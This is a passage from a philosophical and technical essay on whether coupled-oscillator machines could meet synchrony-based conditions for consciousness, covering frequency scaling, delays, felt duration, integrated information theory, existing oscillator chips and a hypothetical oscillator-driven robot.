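- **Fixed band:** the rhythm must have a certain number of cycles per second, such as the 40 to 70 Hz that Crick and Koch once proposed.
- **Ratios:** the length of a cycle matters only in comparison with other times in the system. These include the time signals take to travel, the window in which a part adds up its inputs, and the length of slower rhythms.
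- **Irrelevance:** only the order of the system's states matters, however long each one lasts.

### Multiplying every rate

The phase equations favour no particular frequency. Take a network with natural frequencies ωᵢ and couplings Jᵢⱼ, and multiply all of them by the same number c:

dθᵢ/dt = cωᵢ + Σⱼ cJᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Now measure time in a new unit, s = ct. Dividing both sides by c gives

dθᵢ/ds = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

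This is the original equation. The phases pass through the same values in the same order, only c times as fast.

For example, the pair of oscillators with natural frequencies of 10.1 and 10.0 Hz and a coupling of 0.1 Hz locked 30 degrees apart. Multiplying all three values by ten million gives natural frequencies of 101 and 100 MHz and a coupling of 1 MHz. The oscillators still lock 30 degrees apart, although the faster one's lead falls from 8 milliseconds to 0.8 nanoseconds. The phase difference stays the same only if the coupling grows in proportion to the frequencies and the noise remains the same fraction of a cycle.

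A theory that defines synchrony by phases alone therefore provides no grounds for singling out 40 Hz. An argument for a fixed frequency band must rest on something that is not in the phase equation.

Delay is one such thing. Yeung and Strogatz, in *Time Delay in the Kuramoto Model of Coupled Oscillators*, compare it to a football stadium full of people trying to clap together. Even if they all clapped at the same instant, each would hear the far side late. Their model adds a delay τ to Kuramoto's equation:

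dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + (K/N) Σⱼ sin(θⱼ(t − τ) − θᵢ(t))

In the new time unit, the delay becomes cτ, so speeding up the oscillators changes the equation unless the delay shrinks by the same factor. The dynamics therefore depend on the delay as a fraction of a cycle.

In the human brain, matching areas of the two hemispheres are about 70 to 140 millimetres apart, according to Buzsáki and colleagues (who print micrometres, evidently by mistake). A signal travelling at 10 metres per second would need 7 to 14 milliseconds to cross. Signals in Pollner and colleagues' cables travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 5 picoseconds per millimetre. Allowing 10 picoseconds, in case a chip's wires are slower, gives this comparison:

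| Oscillators | Delay | Fraction of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Distant brain areas at 40 Hz | 10 milliseconds | 0.4 |
| Crickets 3 metres apart, chirping every 300–500 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds | 0.02–0.03 |
| 300 MHz oscillators joined by 1 millimetre of wire | 10 picoseconds | 0.003 |
| 26 GHz oscillators joined by the same wire | 10 picoseconds | 0.26 |

Measured in cycles, the coupling delay is about 130 times shorter on the 300 MHz chip (0.003 cycles) than in the brain (0.4 cycles). Yeung and Strogatz prove that identical, noiseless oscillators can stay in phase only if the delay is within a quarter of a cycle of a whole number of cycles. The chip's delay easily meets this condition, but the brain's does not.

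Strong coupling can rescue the synchrony, but it changes the frequency. The group's common frequency Ω has to satisfy

Ω = ω − K sin(Ωτ)

A group of oscillators with a natural frequency of 40 Hz, in the gamma range, can synchronize at about 21 Hz, in the beta range, when the delay is 10 milliseconds and the coupling is 20 Hz. Wu and Dhamala (2024) derive similar relations for networks with both positive and negative couplings in *Effects of time-delay couplings in the collective frequency of network oscillations*. Delays can therefore partly determine a rhythm's frequency, so it is odd to treat that frequency as a basic requirement.

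Real brains do synchronize gamma rhythms between hemispheres, so this simple model must be incomplete. Buzsáki and colleagues point to fast nerve fibres and simulations in which three or more groups of neurons with similar preferred frequencies synchronized despite the delays between them.

A short wire also doesn't guarantee a quick response. In one of Pollner and colleagues' simulated circuits, a signal takes only 32 picoseconds to travel from the resistor to the vanadium dioxide device. But so little of the voltage gets through on each pass that the signal has to cross about 68 times before the device switches, which takes 2.2 nanoseconds. At 167 MHz, that is more than a third of a cycle. This build-up happens inside a single oscillator, but a signal arriving from a neighbour could be slow to take effect for the same reason.

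Delays also have a lower limit, because light takes a third of a nanosecond to travel 10 centimetres. A machine the size of a brain could therefore keep the brain's delay of 0.4 of a cycle only up to about 1.2 GHz, 30 million times the frequency of the original rhythm. Above that frequency, the machine would have to be smaller to keep the delay at 0.4 of a cycle.

### Large and small brains

The best evidence that the frequency itself matters comes from comparing species. Mammals' brains vary 17,000-fold in volume, yet Buzsáki and colleagues report that most brain rhythms stay in nearly the same frequency bands. Other bodily rhythms vary more across species. Breathing ranges from once every two minutes in large aquatic mammals to 100 times a minute in mice, and *The brain timewise* adds that heart rate falls as animals get bigger.

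Large brains seem to have evolved to devote a good deal of space to keeping their rhythms from slowing down. In mice, signals travelling at 5 metres per second are fast enough to synchronize gamma rhythms in the two hemispheres, but human brains are larger and need faster connections. Thicker fibres carry signals faster. Most of the fibres linking the human hemispheres are under 0.8 micrometres thick, but the thickest 0.1 percent can exceed 10 micrometres. White matter, which consists largely of nerve fibres, takes up 6 percent of the neocortex in hedgehogs and over 40 percent in humans.

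It is unclear whether consciousness itself needs these frequencies or only neurons do. Buzsáki and colleagues explain them entirely in terms of neurons and bodies. How long a neuron adds up its inputs depends on its membrane. Synapses strengthen or weaken according to small differences in timing between the cells they connect. Muscle proteins contract at similar speeds in all mammals. *The brain and its time* suggests that species also share neural timescales because they have to process inputs from much the same environment. None of these reasons would apply to a chip with different parts and no muscles.

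The frequency of sleep spindles, bursts of rhythmic activity typical of dreamless sleep, is also preserved across species. If it is preserved as well as the frequencies of waking rhythms, even though the animal is unconscious, then preservation is not a sign that a rhythm has a special role in experience.

The hippocampal theta rhythm is an exception that fits the ratio position better. It runs at 6 to 10 Hz in rodents, 4 to 6 Hz in carnivores and 1 to 4 Hz in humans. Buzsáki and colleagues speculate that it is slower in species with a larger hippocampus because delays are longer. *A learning-evoked slow-oscillatory architecture paces population activity for offline reactivation* reports a rhythm of about 2 Hz pacing memory activity in people, and interprets it as the same kind of coordination on a slower timescale. If so, at least one function of brain rhythms can survive a large change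 in frequency.

### A slowed brain

A thought experiment can separate the fixed-band position from the ratio position. Suppose a sleeping person's brain slows down by a factor of 100 during a dream, so that a ten-minute dream takes nearly 17 hours. Everything in the brain slows equally, including the ion channels, nerve fibres and synaptic chemistry. The 40 Hz rhythm drops to 0.4 Hz and a delay of 10 milliseconds becomes one second, which is still 0.4 of a cycle.

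According to the ratio position, the sleeper has the same dream. According to the fixed-band position, the dream stops being conscious once the rhythm leaves the required band, even though each neuron still affects the others exactly as before. If the brain then returns to normal speed and the sleeper wakes up, they will describe the dream in the same words either way. As in Chalmers's cases, the report cannot show which position is right, but it seems arbitrary for experience to end at 30 Hz when no relation between the parts of the brain has changed.

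The fixed-band position could still be true, because some physical effects depend on absolute speed. For instance, a changing magnetic field induces a voltage in proportion to how fast it changes, so the slowed brain would induce weaker voltages. Someone who thought these voltages were part of consciousness would have a reason to think absolute frequency matters. But they would need evidence that the voltages matter, and the existing evidence for effects of the brain's fields comes mostly from slow waves.

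Dreaming is a simple case because the outside world hardly affects it. If the sleeper woke while still slowed down, a spoken word lasting half a second would seem as brief as a 5-millisecond sound does normally. The person would miss it, along with most of what happened nearby. So slowing only the brain does change the ratio between the brain's rhythms and the events it has to perceive. This would ruin perception, but dreams suggest that consciousness can continue without much perception.

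### A fast chip in a slow world

Oscillator chips have the opposite problem. Romera and colleagues' oscillators ran at roughly 350 MHz, at least 100,000 times as fast as the resonances that distinguish vowels, which lie between about 500 and 3,500 Hz. A computer therefore had to convert the vowels into microwave signals first, a step that *Microwave neural processing and broadcasting with spintronic nano-oscillators* (2019) describes as accelerating them.

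People move their eyes about four times a second. If a network's input changed at that rate, a 350 MHz oscillator would complete almost 90 million cycles between one view and the next. The network can lock within a tiny fraction of that time, so its synchrony could follow what it perceives, as several theories require, but it would spend nearly all its time holding an unchanged pattern.

Engineers could get around this problem in at least two ways. They could record events and play them back to the chip faster, or put the chip in a simulated environment that runs at the chip's speed. Every ratio could then match the brain's, including the ratio between the speed of the oscillations and the speed of events in the environment.

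The chip could also include slower processes. In the brain, the phase of a slow rhythm often controls the strength of a faster one. The average frequency of each brain rhythm is roughly the same multiple of the one below it, and about ten rhythms cover four orders of magnitude. A chip that went from 300 MHz down to 1 Hz in similar steps would need about twenty rhythms. In the spintronic network that recognized cheeses, a computer slowly ramped the network's currents to link events that were minutes apart. This was a crude substitute, because the oscillators had no slow rhythm of their own.

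### More experience per second?

If a fast machine could be conscious, would it have more experience per second than a person? Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, imagines that probes record all the neural activity of a woman called Simone throughout her life. After her death, people use the recordings to simulate her life several times at different speeds. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades, but all of them perform the same computation. Mogensen assumes for the sake of argument that they also produce the same experiences.

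Many people think that both runs must contain the same amount of pleasure and pain, since Simone could never tell which run she was in. If that is right, the short run contains far more pleasure and pain per second. A 1 GHz ring oscillates 25 million times as fast as a 40 Hz brain wave, and at that speedup an 80-year life would last about 100 seconds. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom rely on this intuition when they argue that digital minds could one day have most of the world's well-being.

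Lee (2013) argues in *Subjective Duration* that experience has no built-in measure of its own length, despite the similar intuition that an hour of pain would feel like two if your neural processing doubled in speed. Each moment in 5 minutes of constant pain has an exact match in 15 minutes of it, with minute 1 matching minute 3, minute 2 matching minute 6, and so on. Lee concludes that there is no intrinsic difference in what the two pains are like, while admitting that this sounds paradoxical. One may seem longer only afterwards.

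Mogensen uses nearly the same matching to argue for a different conclusion. In Mogensen's example, a mind with almost no memory has a constant pain for one second, and then for two. The moments match perfectly, but the longer pain is surely worse. So matching moments do not guarantee equal amounts of pain, and Mogensen thinks the amount may depend on clock time instead. On that view, Simone's one-hour life contains much less pain than the original. The example is persuasive about a constant pain, but experience changes over a life, and a faster brain also gets through more thoughts and feelings per second, which Lee accepts.

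A rhythm might set the rate of experience if perception came in separate frames, like a film. Some researchers connect such frames with the brain's alpha rhythm, at 8 to 12 Hz. Mogensen cites an experiment in which speeding up or slowing down people's alpha rhythms with electrical stimulation changed their judgments of how long a stimulus lasted. This is some evidence against the irrelevance position, although judging a duration differs from feeling it. The result doesn't favour a fixed band either, because the stimulation targeted one rhythm and left much of the brain at its usual speed, so the ratios between rhythms changed too.

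The frame rate is uncertain. Another experiment suggested processing windows of around 450 milliseconds, more than four times as long as an alpha cycle. People see a steady glow when a light flickers above about 60 Hz, but flies can see flicker at over 200 Hz, even though the rhythm linked to attention in flies is only 20 to 30 Hz. A chip with 300 million cycles per second would not necessarily have 300 million frames per second, because most of its cycles might just repeat the one before.

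The main support for the view that frequency is irrelevant comes from the theory of computation. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, specifies the order of steps but not how long they take, so the same computation can take an hour or a century. Mogensen replies that this is a known gap in the model rather than a discovery about minds, since real thinking takes place in time and a full account has to explain how. That is fair, but relative timing might be enough to fill the gap.

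### A system's own timescale

Integrated information theory has a rule for choosing the timescale that matters. One can describe a brain millisecond by millisecond or second by second, and in terms of molecules, neurons or whole regions. The theory calls each level of detail a grain. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), a system is conscious at the grain where its integrated information, φₛ, is highest. *Integrated information theory* (2026), a recent review, gives the same rule.

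The calculation uses the probabilities that one state will follow another and includes no durations in seconds. If every process in a brain took 100 times as long, the same probabilities would hold over steps 100 times as long, and the winning grain would also be 100 times as long. *Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024) uses the theory to derive the feeling of passing time from the pattern of causes and effects in a grid of units whose connections run in one direction. The theory therefore seems to imply that the slowed dreamer has the same dream, which puts it close to the ratio position.

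Marshall and colleagues predict that in human brains, the grain the rule selects should match the finest differences in time that people can consciously perceive, which can be tested. For an oscillator chip, the selected grain is hard to guess. In a 1 GHz ring, each inverter switches in a fraction of a nanosecond, a full cycle takes one nanosecond, and settling with neighbouring rings may take 50 nanoseconds. The rule could select any of these timescales or a different one.

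Noise could determine a system's timescale. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) analyses a system of two units that act as slightly unreliable logic gates. Whether the system scored higher at the fine grain or a coarser one depended on how unreliable the gates were. Two chips with the same circuit and frequency might therefore have different timescales if one were noisier.

Functionalists also need a rule of this kind. Suppose someone checked a normal brain and the slowed one every millisecond. The slowed brain would barely change between checks, so the two would seem to be organized quite differently. Checking the slowed brain every 100 milliseconds instead would make the difference disappear. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that systems with the same internal organization at a given grain share whatever matters for consciousness. It leaves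 open how to choose the grain, though it mentions integrated information as one possible criterion. Until functionalists settle on a criterion, they can say that a fast chip and a slow brain might have the same organization, but they can't say how often to check each one for it.

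## Do existing oscillator machines meet the conditions?

None of today's oscillator machines meets all five conditions, though they fail different ones. Engineers built them to store patterns, find good answers or produce clean microwave signals, so it would be a coincidence if any met all five.

| Machine | (a) Physical rhythm | (b) Synchrony from mutual influence | (c) Pattern depends on content | (d) Rhythm spans the system / affects its signals | (e) Frequency |
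|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-oscillator binding network | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes / no | Above 100 MHz |
| Nine-oscillator vanadium dioxide solver | Yes | Yes for graph colouring, partly for other problems | Partly | Yes / no | About 2 kHz |
| 1,968-oscillator ring chip | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes / no | About 1 GHz |
| Eight-oscillator associative memory | Yes | Influence, but no locking | Partly | No / no | 28–73 kHz |
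| 105,000-oscillator array | Yes | Yes | No | Yes / no | Microwave (26 GHz in a similar array) |

All five meet (a), because their voltages or magnetizations physically rise and fall. All are far too fast for the 40–70 Hz band, but frequency is the easiest property to change. A vanadium dioxide oscillator's period is proportional to its capacitance, so capacitors 50 times as large would slow the nine-oscillator solver from 2 kHz to 40 Hz. Even if only the ratios between timescales matter, the machines fall short, because none has slower rhythms alongside its fast one.

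### Where the synchrony comes from

The 105,000-oscillator array is the strongest candidate for meeting (b). A steady current drives it, so the oscillators aren't following an outside rhythm. Behera and colleagues also found that an oscillator's behaviour depends on the rest of the array. Raising the current raises the frequency, and this effect was about five times as strong in the largest arrays as in the smallest. They attribute this to synchronized neighbours exchanging spin waves, which return energy that an oscillator deep inside a large array would otherwise lose.

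Ising machines are harder to judge because they usually receive a signal at twice the oscillators' frequency. Like a processor's clock, this signal doesn't respond to the circuits it drives. If engineers removed all the couplings but left the signal on, the oscillators would still share one frequency, but each would settle at random into one of two phases. The couplings therefore determine which oscillators share a phase, even when the signal sets their common frequency, so these machines seem to deserve a partial pass. For graph colouring, Maher and colleagues used no injected signal, so the synchrony came entirely from the couplings.

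The eight-oscillator memory that Hölzel and Krischer built has a different problem: its oscillators never lock. Hoppensteadt and Izhikevich's phase-locked memory would meet (b), but they only simulated it.

### Patterns that depend on content

Locking in the binding network depends on the input, since the oscillators locked for most target sequences and few others. The network also tolerates variation, as recognition should. One Cheddar sequence never brought the currents to the values Romera and colleagues had chosen for locking, but the oscillators locked anyway because the currents came close enough.

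But a smoke alarm's ring also depends on whether there is smoke, and few people would say the alarm binds anything. Binding in a brain sorts features into groups, so that red goes with the ball and blue with the box. The three oscillators had only one useful group, and its locking distinguished a match from a mismatch. A larger network in which different groups locked for different inputs would come closer to this. Hopfield's original proposal used 40 neurons to recognize ten spoken digits.

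An Ising machine sorts its elements into groups. The chip in *A 1,968-node coupled ring oscillator circuit for combinatorial optimization problem solving* (Moy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) divides its oscillators differently for different problems. But a programmer enters each problem by changing the couplings, whereas a brain's groups change from one glance to the next while its connections stay much the same. The machine's groups may also differ by chance between two runs on the same problem. *A Probabilistic Behavioral RTL Simulation Framework for Probabilistic Compute Fabrics* notes that small changes in delay can lead to a different answer.

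An associative memory is more like a brain in this respect, because its couplings can stay fixed while the cue determines which pattern emerges. *Delayed Coupling Restores Ising Phase Dynamics in Physical Oscillator Networks* cites a 2026 paper on using fully connected oscillator Ising machines as associative memories, so whether a chip meets (c) may depend on how someone uses it. Even when used as a memory, the chip settles once and then takes no further input until someone loads a new cue.

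The 105,000-oscillator array clearly fails (c) because it has no input to represent. Behera and colleagues think arrays of millions may be possible, but a larger array with one common rhythm would fail for the same reason.

### Something for the rhythm to affect

Four of the machines can have one rhythm across the whole network, which meets the first half of (d). The second half, that the rhythm affects signalling, is more doubtful because these networks have no signals apart from the rhythm. In a ring-oscillator chip, one oscillator passes only the rise and fall of its own voltage to another.

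The effect of a push depends on where the receiving oscillator is in its cycle, so its rhythm does affect how it responds. One could count this as enough to meet this half of (d), but it is true of any coupled oscillators, so the requirement would then exclude no network that met (b). In Singer's account, brain rhythms open and close routes for spikes, which carry information of their own. Godfrey-Smith likewise treats rhythms and cell-to-cell signals as partly distinct. By that standard, the machines have nothing separate for their rhythms to affect.

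An external spectrum analyser detected the locking in the binding network, and Dutta and colleagues used an oscilloscope to read the phases of eight vanadium dioxide oscillators. No other part of either network used the result. Romera and colleagues mention that their oscillators also produce an extra steady voltage when they lock, which an ordinary circuit could detect. If that voltage controlled signals elsewhere in a larger machine, the synchrony would have an effect inside it.

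### Clocks and power grids

The conditions may also be too easy to meet. Huygens's clocks met (a) and (b), and a power grid arguably meets the conditions better than any of the five machines. Its generators rotate in step, and each pulls the others forward or back through the power lines, roughly according to the sine of the phase difference. The rhythm can span a continent, and its frequency of 50 or 60 Hz lies within the band that Crick and Koch proposed. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow slightly, and control systems across the grid respond by increasing output.

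A defender can reply that synchrony is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. The grid could then be synchronized without being conscious, but meeting the conditions could also never show that a machine is conscious. Hunt and Schooler can't easily give this reply, because in their theory synchrony combines small minds into a larger one.

Another reply is that the grid fails (c), because its generators normally stay in step whatever is happening and their rhythm doesn't seem to represent anything. But the frequency falls as the shortage of power grows, and control systems use it to measure the shortage, so it fits Maley's definition of an analog representation. To exclude the grid, a theorist has to require richer content, such as many patterns of synchrony that stand for different things and guide what the system does. This is reasonable, but a digital simulation could have equally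 rich content, so a theorist who relies more on content to exclude the grid has less reason to require a physical rhythm.

Panpsychists can instead accept that some of these systems have minimal experience. They then have to say where each mind begins and ends, and whether there is one per generator, one per country or one for the whole grid. Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues argue in *The “Actor Framework” for artificial consciousness* that knowing a system contains consciousness somewhere is not enough. If a computer were conscious, how people should treat it would depend on whether the subject was a logic gate, a program or the whole processor.

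Their framework consists of seven questions that a theory should answer before anyone uses it to design a conscious machine:

1. What is the minimum condition for any experience at all?
2. What makes experiences more complex?
3. What sets the boundary between one experiencing entity and another?
4. How does information cross that boundary?
5. What determines the content of an experience, including whether it is pleasant or painful?
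6. What can the entity do as a result of its experiences?
7. What kinds of moral actor could it become?

Percy and colleagues scored 21 field theories from 0 to 5 on how detailed their answers to each question were. A score of 3 meant a specific mechanism with something to measure, and no theory reached that level on more than three questions. An electromagnetic version of Hunt and Schooler's theory scored 2 on boundaries, meaning a clear idea without a precise mechanism, and 0 on moral actors. The scores measure detail, not plausibility, so a vague theory could still be right.

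Many of the theories put the boundary where the field becomes strong or orderly enough to stand out from background noise. This is awkward for the spin Hall array, because its spin waves fade gradually towards the two short edges, and more markedly at higher currents. The boundary would cut through the array at no obvious place, shift with the current and fluctuate with the noise. Percy and colleagues add that a system could gain or lose consciousness just because its surroundings became quieter or noisier. They suggest using the field's topology instead, meaning features such as vortices that are either present or absent. Field theories have made little use of this idea so far.

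### A machine that meets all five

A machine could probably meet every condition without any new physics. Picture a small wheeled robot with a camera and about 2,000 electronic oscillators in place of a computer:

- Each oscillator responds to one feature, such as red or a vertical edge, in one patch of the camera's view. It runs at about 40 Hz when the feature is present and idles at 30 Hz when it is absent.
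- Fixed couplings attract active oscillators for neighbouring patches and repel those for distant patches. There is no clock and no injected signal.
- Each oscillator also sends short pulses to other oscillators and to the motor circuits, along separate wires. A pulse has an effect only if it arrives during the half of the cycle when the receiver's voltage is high.

Suppose the robot sees a red ball on its left and a blue box on its right. The ball's oscillators lock together, and the box's oscillators lock together half a cycle behind them. If the motor circuits' own oscillators are in step with the ball's group, the ball's pulses get through and the robot steers left, while the box's pulses arrive at the wrong time. When the ball rolls away, the groups break up and new ones form. The robot would make mistakes, such as treating two touching objects as one, but its synchrony would depend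 on what it saw and would control what it did.

The locking has to be quick. If the robot took in four new views a second, as people do when they move their eyes, each view would last ten cycles at 40 Hz. For two oscillators with equal natural frequencies, a coupling of 2.4 Hz removes 95 percent of a small phase difference in 100 milliseconds, or four cycles. The same coupling can lock oscillators whose natural frequencies differ by up to 4.8 Hz, which is 12 percent of 40 Hz, but not the idle oscillators, which are 10 Hz away. In a larger group, the designer would have to divide the coupling among an oscillator's partners to keep the total from pulling in idle ones.

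### What the robot would still lack

Godfrey-Smith would probably consider this robot a better candidate than any machine in the table, because he thinks robots with good senses come closer to having a point of view than language models do. The robot has only 2,000 oscillators, but that need not count against it. He notes that Hydra, a relative of jellyfish with at most a few thousand neurons, also has large-scale electrical patterns.

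The robot would still lack the membrane-like nodes that he expects an artificial brain to need. He doesn't think such a brain would have to be alive. He also doubts there is a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious systems, so the robot might not clearly be either.

Ned Block has suggested that the constant conversion between electrical and chemical signals in nervous systems might matter instead. The robot has no chemical signals. Godfrey-Smith replies that the conversion makes sense as a way to build a fast network that can learn, but it is hard to see how it would help explain experience.

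Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* makes the more demanding claim that only living things are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. The argument starts from the theory that brains constantly predict their sensory signals, including those from inside the body. In this theory, emotions and moods come from predictions that help keep the body alive. Each cell also keeps itself alive by continually rebuilding its own materials and boundary, which biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production. A neuron's firing can be part of this upkeep, because some spikes seem to prevent damaging oxygen compounds from building up. A chip that copied only the neuron's signals would not reproduce the upkeep.

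A robot could monitor its battery and avoid damage, which Seth accepts as real self-regulation, but it would not produce its own parts. Seth points out that synchrony theories generally don't say whether the same dynamics in another material would be enough for consciousness, so they leave room for the extra requirement that a system produce its own parts.

Seth's argument explains well why so much human experience involves the body, but it is less convincing as a reason to think that experience requires a metabolism. Transistors don't accumulate damaging oxygen compounds, so they don't need protective spikes, and it is unclear why experience should depend on solving a problem they don't have. Seth acknowledges that the argument may be wrong and that life need not be based on carbon.

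In *The conductor model of consciousness, our neuromorphic twins, and the human-AI deal*, Benitez, Pennartz and Senn (2024) are more hopeful about neuromorphic hardware, which imitates the structure and signals of nervous systems. They imagine a baby with a disease of the cortex who receives a flexible neuromorphic implant. The implant learns as the child grows and comes to help with movement, speech and feelings. Engineers then combine what many such implants have learned into a complete artificial brain and put it in a robot. They argue that if every piece could take part in a patient's experience, there is no reason the whole could not be conscious.

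This scenario avoids one objection to replacing neurons with chips, because the implant develops alongside the brain and never has to copy an existing neuron exactly. But each patient still has a partly living brain, which might supply whatever the implant lacks. Even if a hundred patients could each manage with a different part replaced, it wouldn't follow that anyone could manage with all the parts replaced.

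Benitez and colleagues' theory requires an agent to represent an inner world as well as the outer one, to have a mechanism (the "conductor") that tells them apart, and to have a sense of self that feelings can influence. It doesn't require synchrony. The wheeled robot meets all five synchrony conditions, but it would fail this test because it can't imagine a ball that isn't there.

### What experiments on the robot could show

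If the robot were built, researchers could test what its rhythm does by changing it and observing the behaviour, unlike in the fly experiments. They could add random timing errors of 1 millisecond, then of 10 milliseconds, which would almost abolish synchrony at 40 Hz. If only the larger errors made the robot confuse the ball with the box, and the number of pulses stayed the same, this would show that its perception depends on synchrony.

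A field theorist would ask whether the robot's electromagnetic field affects its output. According to Percy and colleagues, McFadden's theory requires a field of about 2 to 4 millivolts per millimetre in the brain, because that is strong enough to influence neurons. For a machine, they suggest checking whether the field affects any component that helps determine the output. Engineers could test this by putting metal shields between the robot's oscillators and leaving the wires in place. If nothing changed, the field would probably play no part in determining the output.

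The field would also need complex content. Under McFadden's theory, strong but simple fields, such as those in some epileptic seizures, are unconscious, and the single rhythm of the 105,000-oscillator array would presumably be unconscious too. Percy and colleagues think the theory gives more reason to watch networks of light-based oscillators and coherent Ising machines, which use pulses of light as spins.

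This kind of experiment could not show whether the robot feels anything, because the robot would steer the same way if engineers replaced its oscillators with a fast digital simulation that sent the same pulses at the same times. Seth notes that there are no reliable tests for consciousness outside humans and perhaps some other animals.

A measurement based on integrated information theory would not get around this. Ulhaq (2024) proposes using the theory to study brain-like hardware in *Neuromorphic Correlates of Artificial Consciousness*, but acknowledges that the calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of elements grows. Ten elements with two states each have 1,024 possible combined states. The robot's 2,000 oscillators would have about 10⁶⁰², even if each had only two possible phases.

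People would be more informative subjects because they can say what they see. Suppose researchers disturbed the timing of neurons in someone's visual cortex without changing how often those neurons fired, and the person began to see a red ball and a blue box as a blue ball and a red box. That would be good evidence that synchrony helps determine what people experience. It would not show that the rhythm has to be physical, since a simulation can reproduce the same timing.
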